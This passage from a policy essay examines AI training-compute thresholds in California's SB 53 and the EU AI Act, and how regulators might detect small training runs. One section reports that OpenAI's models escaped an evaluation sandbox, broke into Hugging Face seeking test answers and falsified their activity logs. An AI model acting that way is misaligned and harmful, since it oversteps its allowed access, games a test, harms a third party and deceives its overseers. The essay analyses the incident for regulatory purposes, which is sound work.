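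Anthropic is not a small developer, and Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year. A run just under 10^26 FLOP would cost about $440 million at the rental price assumed earlier, and almost no small team could afford it even on newer, cheaper hardware.

The disclosure corrects the estimated compute of models that already existed. It doesn't show that progress has become faster than the trend, because measuring a rate of progress requires two comparable models from different dates. Nesov guesses that the pre-training improvements that became available in 2026 amount to about a threefold gain, which is an ordinary year's progress by the older estimates. McCandlish predicts that progress will speed up as AI takes over more of the algorithmic research.

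The news does change the calculation for developers who are catching up. Suppose V4-Pro matched a closed model released six months earlier. If the closed model took 10^26 FLOP to train, the compute needed for that performance fell about 110-fold a year. If it took 3 × 10^25, the compute needed fell about tenfold a year, which matches the trend. Some of followers' apparent efficiency may therefore come from overestimates of the leaders' compute.

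The American threshold of 10^26 clearly missed some models of the kind lawmakers meant it to cover. "Most" implies that at least one Claude model exceeded it, so Anthropic would remain a frontier developer under SB 53. For its models below the threshold, it would be exempt only from the duties that apply to individual frontier models, such as publishing a transparency report at release. Anthropic publishes reports on its models anyway, but a less willing company could lawfully stop doing so. The European threshold is ten times lower and would still catch every Claude model above 10^25.

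McCandlish thinks a lower US threshold, which his company, Anthropic, has supported since June, might affect Anthropic more than its rivals because it believes it trains models more efficiently. But he concedes that Anthropic can't see its rivals' training data. Other leading laboratories keep their figures secret for competitive reasons, so nobody outside them knows how many of their models also fall below the current threshold.

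### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident

IT之家 also reports that McCandlish said the Hugging Face incident fell outside regulation because of reliance on the 10^26 threshold. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced in July 2026 that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models. The other evidence suggests that training compute was at most one of several reasons the law didn't apply.

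OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off, in an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, reasoning that it might store the test answers. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. About 700 AI agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, and agents also falsified parts of their activity logs.

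SB 53 requires developers to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. But KQED explains that the duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. At a legislative hearing in August, an official from the emergency office said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The official meant the definition of a reportable incident, not a training-compute threshold.

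SB 53 also requires developers to report when a frontier model deceives them to get around controls, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. This exclusion is less clear-cut than the requirement of harm. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not falsified logs, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion didn't apply. The deception would still have to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and the state evidently did not think the incident qualified.

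Even if SB 53 had no compute line, California would probably have received no report of the break-in, because it caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm and the models were in an evaluation. If the legislature had instead kept the line and required reports of any serious break-in by a model, the duty to report this one would depend on whether the models involved were trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, GPT-5.6 Sol or a more capable unreleased one. McCandlish may therefore be right that the compute line would have excluded at least one of them, but removing the line would probably not have been enough to require a report.

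The narrow definition was a political choice. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers responded to the bill's opponents by excluding models below the compute threshold, raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, dropping independent audits and limiting some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that lawmakers weakened the provision on hacking incidents. The narrow definition fits poorly with the act's own findings, which are reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). They describe incident reports as a way for the government to respond when dangerous capabilities emerge, and that response should ideally come before anyone dies.

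SB 53 also covers models that a developer uses only internally. It requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use (LegiScan, *CA SB53*). But a summary of a company's own assessment is no substitute for a report of an actual break-in.

The proposed changes would each address a gap that the incident exposed, and none depends on changing the compute threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to have developers watch for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. California published its own recommendations in November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California,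 2026) proposes broader incident reporting, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and state power to order an emergency shutdown.

The incident is weak evidence about small developers, since OpenAI is among the largest. But it shows drafters that a model can exceed every compute threshold and still fall outside the duty that matters if the law defines that duty too narrowly.

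### Hooker's critique and the case for a rough filter

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds were short-sighted and likely to fail. Hooker mainly argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so a threshold based on past models is a poor guide to future ones.

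Part of Hooker's argument is that small models keep overtaking large ones. Falcon 180B, released in 2023 by a research institute in Abu Dhabi, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train by the usual formula. Meta's Llama 3 8B beat it the following year with about a fifth of the compute. Hooker also points to techniques that improve a model after its initial training, including fine-tuning, distillation and letting it reason step by step, which add a great deal of capability for little or no training compute. Scaling laws predict a model's loss fairly well, but they are much less reliable at predicting the particular abilities on which its risk depends.

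California Governor Gavin Newsom made a related complaint when he vetoed SB 1047 that year, writing that a focus on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", according to KQED.

Defenders of thresholds reply that an initial filter, of the kind Heim and Koessler propose, only has to be roughly right. It can rank many models wrongly without causing trouble. For example, Falcon and Llama 3 8B are both below even the European threshold, so no regulator needed to know which was better. Errors matter only when they put a leading model on the wrong side of the threshold.

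This is a good answer to many of Hooker's examples, but not to the Claude models. If most of a leading laboratory's releases in a year fall below the American threshold, including some that advance the frontier, then the threshold isn't serving the one purpose its defenders give for it. Hooker was right that a fixed threshold would stop fitting the models it was meant for, and this happened about three years after the executive order that introduced the American one.

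The critique is less persuasive as an argument against using compute in thresholds at all. McCandlish, who is well placed to know, still regards compute as an important foundation of AI research. If Nesov's guesses are correct, Anthropic's strongest models are also the ones that took the most compute. Within one laboratory at one time, more compute still seems to produce a better model. But the amount of compute that corresponds to a given capability has changed, which is a reason to revise the threshold or to stop relying on it alone.

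### Who builds the models that the thresholds miss

None of the capable general-purpose models in these cases came from an unknown small team, and the one truly cheap project produced a puzzle solver. The clearest example of a model the thresholds missed came from Anthropic. The next most plausible came from DeepSeek, a company with perhaps 50,000 advanced chips.

Large efficiency gaps between well-funded developers are not new, either. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment written mostly by Claude, notes that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched two later families of models on a test of common sense with about a tenth of their compute. The comment finds nothing in Gopher's published methods that obviously explains this, so a laboratory can evidently have a tenfold efficiency advantage on some tasks without outsiders understanding why.

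The record is biased because it contains only models whose developers chose to publish something about them. It would miss a small team that had a secret method and didn't want attention. Finding no such team in the record is therefore only weak evidence that none exists, although a team that used a dangerous model would probably leave some trace.

The next miss is more likely to come from a mid-sized developer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably have less than half of the world's total. Much of the rest belongs to companies that use it for other purposes or to run existing models, but what remains could be enough for many organisations to do a training run of 10^25 FLOP, with much less scrutiny than Anthropic or OpenAI would attract.

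| Case | Small developer? | General gain? | Faster than the trend? | Missed by the legal line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | Yes | Unclear; from 3-fold to 350-fold a year, depending on the comparison | Below both lines, but behind the best closed models |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | Yes, mainly in reasoning | It quickly followed a jump that OpenAI had made | Arguably by both, though neither law yet applied |
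| Open-weight models of early 2026 | No | Yes | No clear sign of it | Below the US line but months behind the leaders; V4-Pro may be above the EU line |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Yes, though inside a large company | No | Only on puzzles | No; there was nothing dangerous to catch |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | No | Yes | Unknown | Yes, by the US line; the EU line catches those above 10^25 |

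## Detecting a training run below the threshold

A developer in the United States that stays below the compute threshold doesn't have to tell a regulator about its training run. The regulator might still learn of it from the company that rents out the chips, from an employee, or by testing the finished model. The chance of that depends heavily on how many chips the run needs.

### How many chips, and for how long

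An NVIDIA H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40% of full speed, which is typical for training, that is about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so

time in seconds = C / (4 × 10^14 × number of chips)

A cluster of 1,000 H100s performs 10^24 FLOP in about a month and 10^25 in nine and a half months. Sixteen H100s, which fit in two servers, would take about five years to perform 10^24.

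An H100 rented for $2.95 an hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, a run of 10^24 FLOP, which takes about 694,000 chip-hours, would cost about $2 million. The earlier figure of $4.4 million assumed older A100 chips. *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, lists a higher price of $5.19 an hour in US regions, ahead of an update due in October 2026. The same run would cost $3.6 million at that price.

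H100 rental prices change quickly. On the trading platform Ornn, they rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to early September, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. But even the AWS price is only about three times the $1.70 that one-year contracts cost in October 2025, a small difference compared with what a better algorithm could save. The table is for a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP with the reference method.

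| Algorithmic gain | Compute needed (FLOP) | Time on 1,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Rent at $2.95 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 7.9 years | 32,000 | $205 million |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 9.5 months | 3,200 | $20 million |
| 100-fold | 10^24 | 29 days | 320 | $2 million |
| 10,000-fold | 10^22 | 7 hours | 3 or 4 | $20,000 |

At 700 watts each, 32,000 chips draw 22 megawatts before cooling and need a building large enough to house and power them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) predicts that satellites will be very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 or more H100s, somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000, and no use for clusters of 100. With a hundredfold gain, the developer could do the run on 320 chips, which would fit in 40 servers in a rented room. Its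 experiments beforehand would take more chip time, so the table understates how much activity there is to detect.

### What the developer knows

The developer has the earliest and most complete information about a new method. Before the main run, it has probably compared the method with an old one in small experiments, and nobody outside has a comparable measurement of g. A report from the developer could reveal a new algorithm before the main run if the law requires disclosure of methods and early results as well as total compute.

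SB 53 only encourages incident reports from developers below its threshold. The EU AI Act requires companies that put a general-purpose model on the European market to keep technical documentation, including the training compute and a description of the training process, and to show it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, so this duty starts at a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. But the office can only request documentation from developers it knows about. Models under free and open-source licences are mostly exempt, and the duty generally does not cover a model that a team keeps to itself.

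A regulator also needs to be able to check what a developer reports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which the owner of a data centre records what every chip did and inspectors rerun some of the jobs to check the record. The owner has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run. This gets more intrusive as the threshold falls, because the owner has to account for more of the chip-hours. With 1,000 H100s, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 79% of a year's chip-hours, so the owner can rule one out by accounting for about 21% of them. Ruling out a run of 10^24 FLOP requires accounting for 92%.

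### What a cloud company knows

AWS charges its reservation fee when the customer books, so it knows the number of chips and the start and end dates before the run begins, and can calculate the most compute the customer could use. AWS quotes an executive at Canva, a design software company, on getting access to up to 512 H100s at a time to train larger models. That many chips would perform 10^24 FLOP in about eight weeks.

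Ordinary companies rent computing power at this scale, and nothing suggests that Canva is doing anything dangerous. A booking tells the cloud company how large a machine the customer wants, but not what algorithm the customer will use or whether it is training a model or running a finished one. Traffic between the chips would help distinguish training from running, since training with current methods needs far more of it.

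A reporting rule would also have to cover many companies. An October survey of advertised H100 prices in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) drew on 34 providers. Each provider would see only the computing a customer did with it, so someone would have to add up the customer's use across providers. A developer that owns its chips would not appear in the reports.

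The current chip shortage may help regulators. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that on-demand capacity had sold out across all chip types by early 2026. A small team that wants several hundred chips probably has to negotiate for them well ahead, which gives the provider time to ask questions.

The US government has tried to collect this information before. Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to write a rule making American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models. The department proposed one in January 2024 but had not finished it when the order was revoked.

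### Registers of chips and clusters

A register would cover owners as well as renters. The same executive order required companies to report any cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. The 1,000-chip cluster in the example would have been about a hundredth of that size.

Chips are easier to track than most goods because so few companies make them. NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory over searching for hidden data centres. One reason is that distributed training splits the work on one model across several sites, so no single site has to be large. Chips could also help prove where they are by answering signals from servers at known locations, although current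 chips probably need better protection against tampering first.

Older stock is harder. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. They also rate how useful various methods would be to a government looking for clusters on its own territory:

| Method | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting by owners | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
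| Sales and supply records | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |
| Interviews and informants | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Somewhat | – | – |
| Electricity monitoring | Somewhat | – | – | – |
| Whistleblowers | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
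| Time to register clusters above this size | 1 day | 10 days | 100 days | 2 years |

These ratings are judgements, and they assume a government with treaty powers and help from its intelligence services. A state technology department has neither. The top row also depends on owners filling in the form honestly, and those with something to hide are the least likely to do so.

A regulator can use a register to see who could do a training run of a given size before anyone does it. But the register contains nothing about methods, so if one of 500 registered owners had found a hundredfold algorithmic gain, the regulator could not identify that owner from its entry.

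### Employees, papers and hiring

An employee can report that the team has a method far better than anything published, which no register records. The warning could come before the main run, or even before the team has rented any chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to work, and unlike most of the paper's other proposals, they need no new technology. But a team of five has at most five potential whistleblowers, and they have probably known each other for years.

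American law currently does little to encourage those five to report. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers only if they work for a frontier developer, which excludes teams that train with fewer than 10^26 operations. California's general whistleblower law covers reports of illegal conduct, but training a dangerous model below the threshold doesn't violate SB 53. Extending SB 53's protection to employees of all AI developers would cost very little, and the state wouldn't have to know in advance which ones might train a dangerous model.

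Publications are the only public source that directly describes a new algorithm. The Transformer paper appeared three years before GPT-3, which would have given ample warning to anyone who understood its significance. But publishing also gives the method to every other developer, so a team with a valuable secret will keep quiet. Occasionally, a lack of publications can itself reveal secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing, and inferred that a bomb project was under way.

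Hiring gives a vaguer signal. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. The DeepSeek-V3 paper lists 199 authors and the Kimi K2 paper lists 168. If a dozen well-known researchers left for an unknown company, others in the field would notice, and officials could ask what they were working on. Watching for such moves would miss a team of unknown researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that work on a different kind of machine intelligence might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware, which is close to the scenario Byrnes describes.

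### Tests after release

Officials can test a finished model only if they know it exists and can get access to it. These tests also come late, perhaps too late to act on the results if the developer has already published the weights. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and Barnett calls verifying that a model has been deleted an unsolved problem.

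A strong test result doesn't by itself show that a developer has found a new algorithm. The developer might have distilled someone else's model, or done a much larger run than anyone realised. Regulators can infer more from the result if they also have a trustworthy compute figure. Suppose a model performs like reference models trained with 10^26 FLOP, while cloud records show that its developer never had access to more than 10^24. If officials can rule out distillation, the algorithmic gain, g, is about 100. They then know that other developers could soon do the same, and roughly how much compute it would take them. Officials need both the model and the cloud records to work this out, and a provider may not have kept the records unless it was told to.

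### The strictest design

Scher and colleagues would have governments use nearly all of these sources at once. They work at MIRI, and they want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely. Their draft agreement sets its limits by training compute:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal. For further training of models that already exist, the limit is 10^23.
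- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must first submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without asking.

To make this enforceable, any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility. Governments register each cluster's location, chips and connections, update the register every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors can use cameras, power readings and reruns of declared jobs to check what the chips are doing. If one country suspects a hidden site in another, and the coalition's executive council agrees, inspectors get access within 24 hours.

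The limit of 16 is a compromise. Very few individuals own that many H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and smaller clusters are extremely hard to find. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. This is less than the five years given earlier because they assume better use of the chips and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast. Even the 16-chip limit may be optimistic, because the draft gives governments 120 days to find every cluster above it, although its appendix puts the expected time for the smallest ones at two years.

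The design would still be a serious obstacle for a small team with a secret method. Sixteen H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year at 16-bit precision. In the first section's invented example, danger begins at an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so a team hiding on 16 chips for a year would need a 1,500-fold algorithmic gain to reach it. A team staying just below the American threshold would need a gain of just over threefold.

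This is also the only arrangement here that would routinely show officials a new algorithm before the main run. Inspectors would check that the training code uses only approved methods, and finding an unfamiliar one would be grounds to stop the run. The agreement also restricts the research that produces such methods. But runs below 10^22 FLOP would get no such check, and much of the monitoring technology doesn't exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that most of the approaches it reviews need years of development, though inspectors with physical access could often be used instead.

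### How algorithmic progress wears the design down

*The Closing Window*, by Barnett, a co-author of the draft agreement, examines how governments could lose the ability to enforce something like it. As algorithms improve, developers become able to train dangerous models in monitored data centres with less than 10^24 FLOP, so the authorities have to lower the limit. Dangerous runs also start to fit on unmonitored clusters that are too small to require registration, so the authorities have to lower the size at which clusters must be registered. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

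The second problem could arrive fairly soon. If a dangerous run needs 1,000 H100s today, 16 will be enough to finish it in the same time once the compute required falls about 63-fold. That would take 3.8 years if the requirement falls threefold a year, and 1.8 years if tenfold. Distributed training would shorten these times, because a developer could combine several permitted clusters.

Barnett lists 15 ways to lose control and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Failures of chip monitoring are reversible, losing track of existing hardware is difficult to reverse, and continued algorithmic progress is "almost impossible" to reverse, as is the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett explains this rating most fully for models, which anyone can copy and nobody can prove they have deleted. The same reasoning presumably applies even more strongly to training methods. Police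 can confiscate a chip, but they can't make everyone who has read about a method forget it, and a method may take only a few pages to write down. Governments could lower the thresholds again, but each time they would have to monitor more people and smaller machines.

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and the calculation assumes that progress carries over to small runs. If many of the largest gains depend on scale, as the MIT experiments suggest, 16 chips will remain inadequate for longer. Barnett would reply that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so governments should act early. He recommends measures that stop short of a ban, namely tracking chips now, steering small buyers towards cloud rental instead of direct sales, protecting whistleblowers, and requiring developers to report capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles. But he says such measures are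 less useful to a government that is content with much lower assurance, which may well include a state that relies on developers' own safety reports.

### The price in privacy and ordinary research

At the November price, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $20,000. Under the draft agreement, a doctoral student with a modest grant would need written approval from two governments for a larger run. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 in Barnett's earlier study would also have needed this approval, though FlashAttention would not.

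The cluster rule would also apply widely, because three standard eight-chip servers in one building are enough to count, and many university departments, hospitals and start-ups could own that many. They might have to move the servers to a monitored facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this too burdensome, since cloud customers already work that way, but it might be for a hospital that keeps its servers on site to protect patient records.

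Inspectors would also have access to the training data for any run above 10^22 FLOP, which the draft acknowledges could include health records, banking data and trade secrets. The draft requires supervised access and logs, and forbids inspectors from removing storage devices. Researchers could face interviews about their work and monitoring of their employment. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. That argument may persuade someone who shares their view of superintelligence, but the powers seem much harder to justify for a legislature trying to prevent the kind of catastrophe SB 53 defines.

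A narrower rule could require cloud companies to report any customer that uses more than about 700,000 H100-hours (10^24 FLOP), or the equivalent on other chips, within a year. The report would contain the customer's name, the number of chips and the dates, but no code or data. The rule would miss developers that own their chips, and many reported customers would be running chatbots or training image generators. But if a reported customer later released a surprisingly capable model, officials would know how little compute it had taken.

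## Setting the threshold and moving it over time

A rule that only makes cloud companies report a customer's name can start at 10^24 FLOP without doing much harm. Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports burden developers more, so legislators have set the thresholds for those duties at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. They now have to decide whether to raise, lower or keep these thresholds.

The compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, so a threshold meant to cover every model with that capability has to fall too. But the largest training runs are growing 4.6-fold a year on the trend that Epoch AI extrapolates, so a threshold meant to cover only the leading models has to rise. In the table, both thresholds start at 10^26 and r is 10.

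| Years from now | Threshold that follows a fixed capability | Threshold that follows the largest runs | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1 |
| 1 | 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 46 |
| 2 | 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 2,100 |

Even if r is only 3, the two thresholds are 190-fold apart after two years. No single number can do both jobs for long.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, described this dilemma in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. If the government keeps raising the threshold, it regulates only the largest domestic companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If it leaves the threshold at 10^26, it eventually oversees much of the industry.

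Ball says the problem arises because compute is a cost. The Dodd-Frank Act, an American banking law, regulates banks according to the capital they hold. Few banks will shrink to escape it, because companies generally want to grow. But AI developers are always trying to get the same result from less compute, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

That extra reason is weak when the threshold only triggers paperwork. At the November rental price, halving a 10^26 run saves about $100 million, which must be far more than a transparency report costs. Some of Ball's evidence is also about model size rather than training compute. He cites a Cohere model that beat the original GPT-4 with about an eighteenth of its parameters, but a smaller model can take just as much compute to train if it is trained on more text. His main point still holds, because developers will cut compute whether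 or not anyone regulates it.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published that autumn in reply, defends thresholds as a way to spare small firms. Without one, a regulator would have to require expensive tests of dangerous capabilities on every new model, and only the largest companies could afford them. Other measures, such as the number of users, track capability less closely and are often unavailable until the model is in use. The essay proposes testing every model above the threshold and raising the threshold if the tests find nothing dangerous.

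Test results showing that models are harmless go out of date, though. If tests find that models trained with 10^26 FLOP are safe today, and r is 10, then a year from now the same evidence will cover models trained with only 10^25 FLOP. A regulator who raises the threshold after each round of good results is relying on methods staying the same. Transformer leaves open whether thresholds should rise or fall in the long run, because it is about how to spot dangerous capabilities when they first emerge. Ball's worry about smaller companies is mostly about what happens after those capabilities emerge.

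### How many models a fixed number would cover

Ball warned that a fixed threshold would cover much of the industry, and two forecasts from spring 2025 estimated how many models such a threshold would cover. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) used data on notable models from 2017 to 2023 to simulate how later releases would be distributed by training compute, then counted the models above each threshold. They forecast, with 90% confidence, 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 45 to 148 above 10^26. They also expected each year to add more models than the year before.

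Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the largest training run from investment, hardware prices and the length of training. The researchers assumed that other models would be distributed below that run much as they had been since 2010, with an adjustment for how many cluster near the top, and then drew samples to count the models above each threshold. The median forecast was about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and about 80 in an aggressive one. By the start of 2030, the median was over 200, with 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one.

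The count rises quickly because training compute grows across the whole distribution while the threshold stays fixed. At 4.6-fold a year, the largest run grows about 2,000-fold in five years, so a threshold that only the leading models once exceeded is eventually exceeded by many others.

So far the number of models above 10^26 seems to have risen more slowly than the median forecast. Epoch AI projected about ten by 2026, but in October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported that outside analysts could identify only a few. McCandlish's disclosure about Anthropic's 2026 models is further evidence of slower growth. The figure for the start of 2027 is probably closer to 10 than to 30, though nobody outside the laboratories can count exactly.

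Outside counts of models above 10^25 FLOP also depend partly on test scores. Epoch AI looked for models that scored at least as well as the weakest models known to have used that much compute, then estimated the compute of each. This was a sensible way to find candidates when the method was new, but as algorithms improve, a good score becomes weaker evidence of how much compute a developer used.

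The number of models a law covers could be higher than either forecast implies. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model, but a statute might count each version separately. Epoch AI also leaves out models that developers never announce, whereas SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. However, the law would cover far fewer companies than models, and Ball's concern about burdens on the industry depends on the number of companies.

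### Five ways to write the threshold

If a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP using a secret method that is 100 times as compute-efficient as the reference method, the model performs like one trained with 10^26 FLOP using the reference method. Whether the law applies depends on how the drafter wrote the threshold.

| Design | Example | Would it cover the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 10^26 or 10^25 FLOP | No |
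| Share of the largest run so far | A tenth of a 10^27 run | No |
| Effective compute | 10^25 FLOP, measured against a fixed reference method | Yes, if the developer reports its gain honestly |
| Scheduled cut | 10^26 FLOP, cut tenfold every year | No; a run of that size reaches the threshold in two years |
| Official with power to amend | 10^26 FLOP until the official changes it | Only after the official finds out and lowers it below 10^24 |

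A fixed threshold covers a training run of 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $2 million, only if the threshold is set below that number. A general threshold of 10^23 would probably have covered at least 324 models that Epoch AI knew of in May 2025. A drafter could instead set a low threshold for one dangerous field and leave the general threshold unchanged. President Biden's executive order did this, with a threshold of 10^23 for models trained on biological sequences such as DNA. That would have covered a biological model trained with 10^24 FLOP regardless of its method, but AlphaFold, at about 10^20, would have been far below it.

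A threshold set relative to the largest run would keep the number of covered models stable, but it works badly for covering small developers. Kumar and Manning forecast that if it covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, 14 to 16 new models a year would qualify from 2025 to 2028. To cover the 10^24 run when the largest is 10^27, the share would have to be below one-thousandth. After a year of growth in the largest run, the same share would give a threshold of almost 4.6 × 10^24, and a developer still training at 10^24 would be exempt again.

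Such a rule also depends on a figure that the leading laboratories keep secret. An error as large as Nesov's for Claude Opus 4 would change the threshold for every developer by a factor of three or more. An agency would have to obtain the figure in confidence and publish the resulting threshold each year so that developers could tell before training whether the law applied to them.

Effective compute is the only one of the five that responds immediately to a secret gain. The run in the example uses 10^24 FLOP with a hundredfold gain, so its effective compute is 10^26 FLOP, which is ten times a threshold of 10^25 and equal to one of 10^26. For developers who use published methods, the rule works like steadily lowering a raw-compute threshold, because their gain over a fixed reference also grows every year. If that gain grows tenfold a year, they reach an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP with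 10^25 FLOP of actual compute after one year and 10^24 after two.

The gain is hard to measure, especially if it depends on scale, and the developer has an obvious reason to report a low figure. Requiring the developer to disclose whatever comparisons it has already run would be more workable, but a regulator would still need some way to learn that the developer exists.

Cutting the threshold on a schedule avoids the measurement and gives everyone years of notice. A threshold that starts at 10^26 reaches a run of 10^24 after 2 years if it falls tenfold a year, and after 4.2 years if it falls threefold. Starting from 10^25, it takes half as long. But the legislature has to guess the right rate in advance, and Ho's 80% interval for the pace of progress runs from 2 to 50. Nor can the legislature foresee a sudden gain. The schedule would also need a minimum, because four tenfold cuts would take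 the threshold from 10^26 to 10^22, where a run costs about $20,000.

An official with power to amend the threshold can respond to a sudden gain after learning of it. This works well for a newly published method, because if everyone can now get a 100-fold gain, there is a good case for lowering the threshold 100-fold. It works less well for a secret method, because the official would have to cover every developer above 10^24 to reach the one using it.

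A legislature could combine the last two designs by writing a yearly cut in the threshold into the statute and letting an official suspend it. The threshold would then fall by default, whereas under current laws it stays the same unless somebody acts to change it.

### Who can change the number

The Center for Data Innovation points out that Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to amend the threshold in response to improvements in algorithms and hardware. The Commission can do this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't require a new statute, though either the European Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months. The Commission has not yet changed the threshold from the original 10^25 FLOP.

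California's lawmakers twice considered giving a state agency or official similar power, but neither proposal became law. In 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 gave the power to the Attorney General, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). By September the bill no longer included that power, and the committee described yearly recommendations in its place.

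California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* assigns this review to the Department of Technology. The department must consider federal and international thresholds and follow a federal definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow. It then reports to the Legislature, which would have to pass a bill to change anything.

The first report is due on January 1, 2027. The California Department of Technology accepted public comments until June 1, 2026. As of August, the state's register of agency reports listed no filing (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

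Neither procedure is likely to affect small developers much, because both use standards that move with the most advanced AI. California's review is supposed to ensure that "frontier model" applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and that "frontier developer" applies to companies at the frontier. The EU Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

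Suppose the 10^24 run produces a model as capable as last year's best, which was dangerous. The new model is just as dangerous, even though its capabilities are no longer at the frontier. Under the statute, the Department of Technology could still correctly recommend raising the threshold as the leading developers' runs grew. A drafter who wants the review to address small developers has to require a different assessment, such as how much compute a developer now needs to reach a specified dangerous capability.

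### The dispute over 10^25

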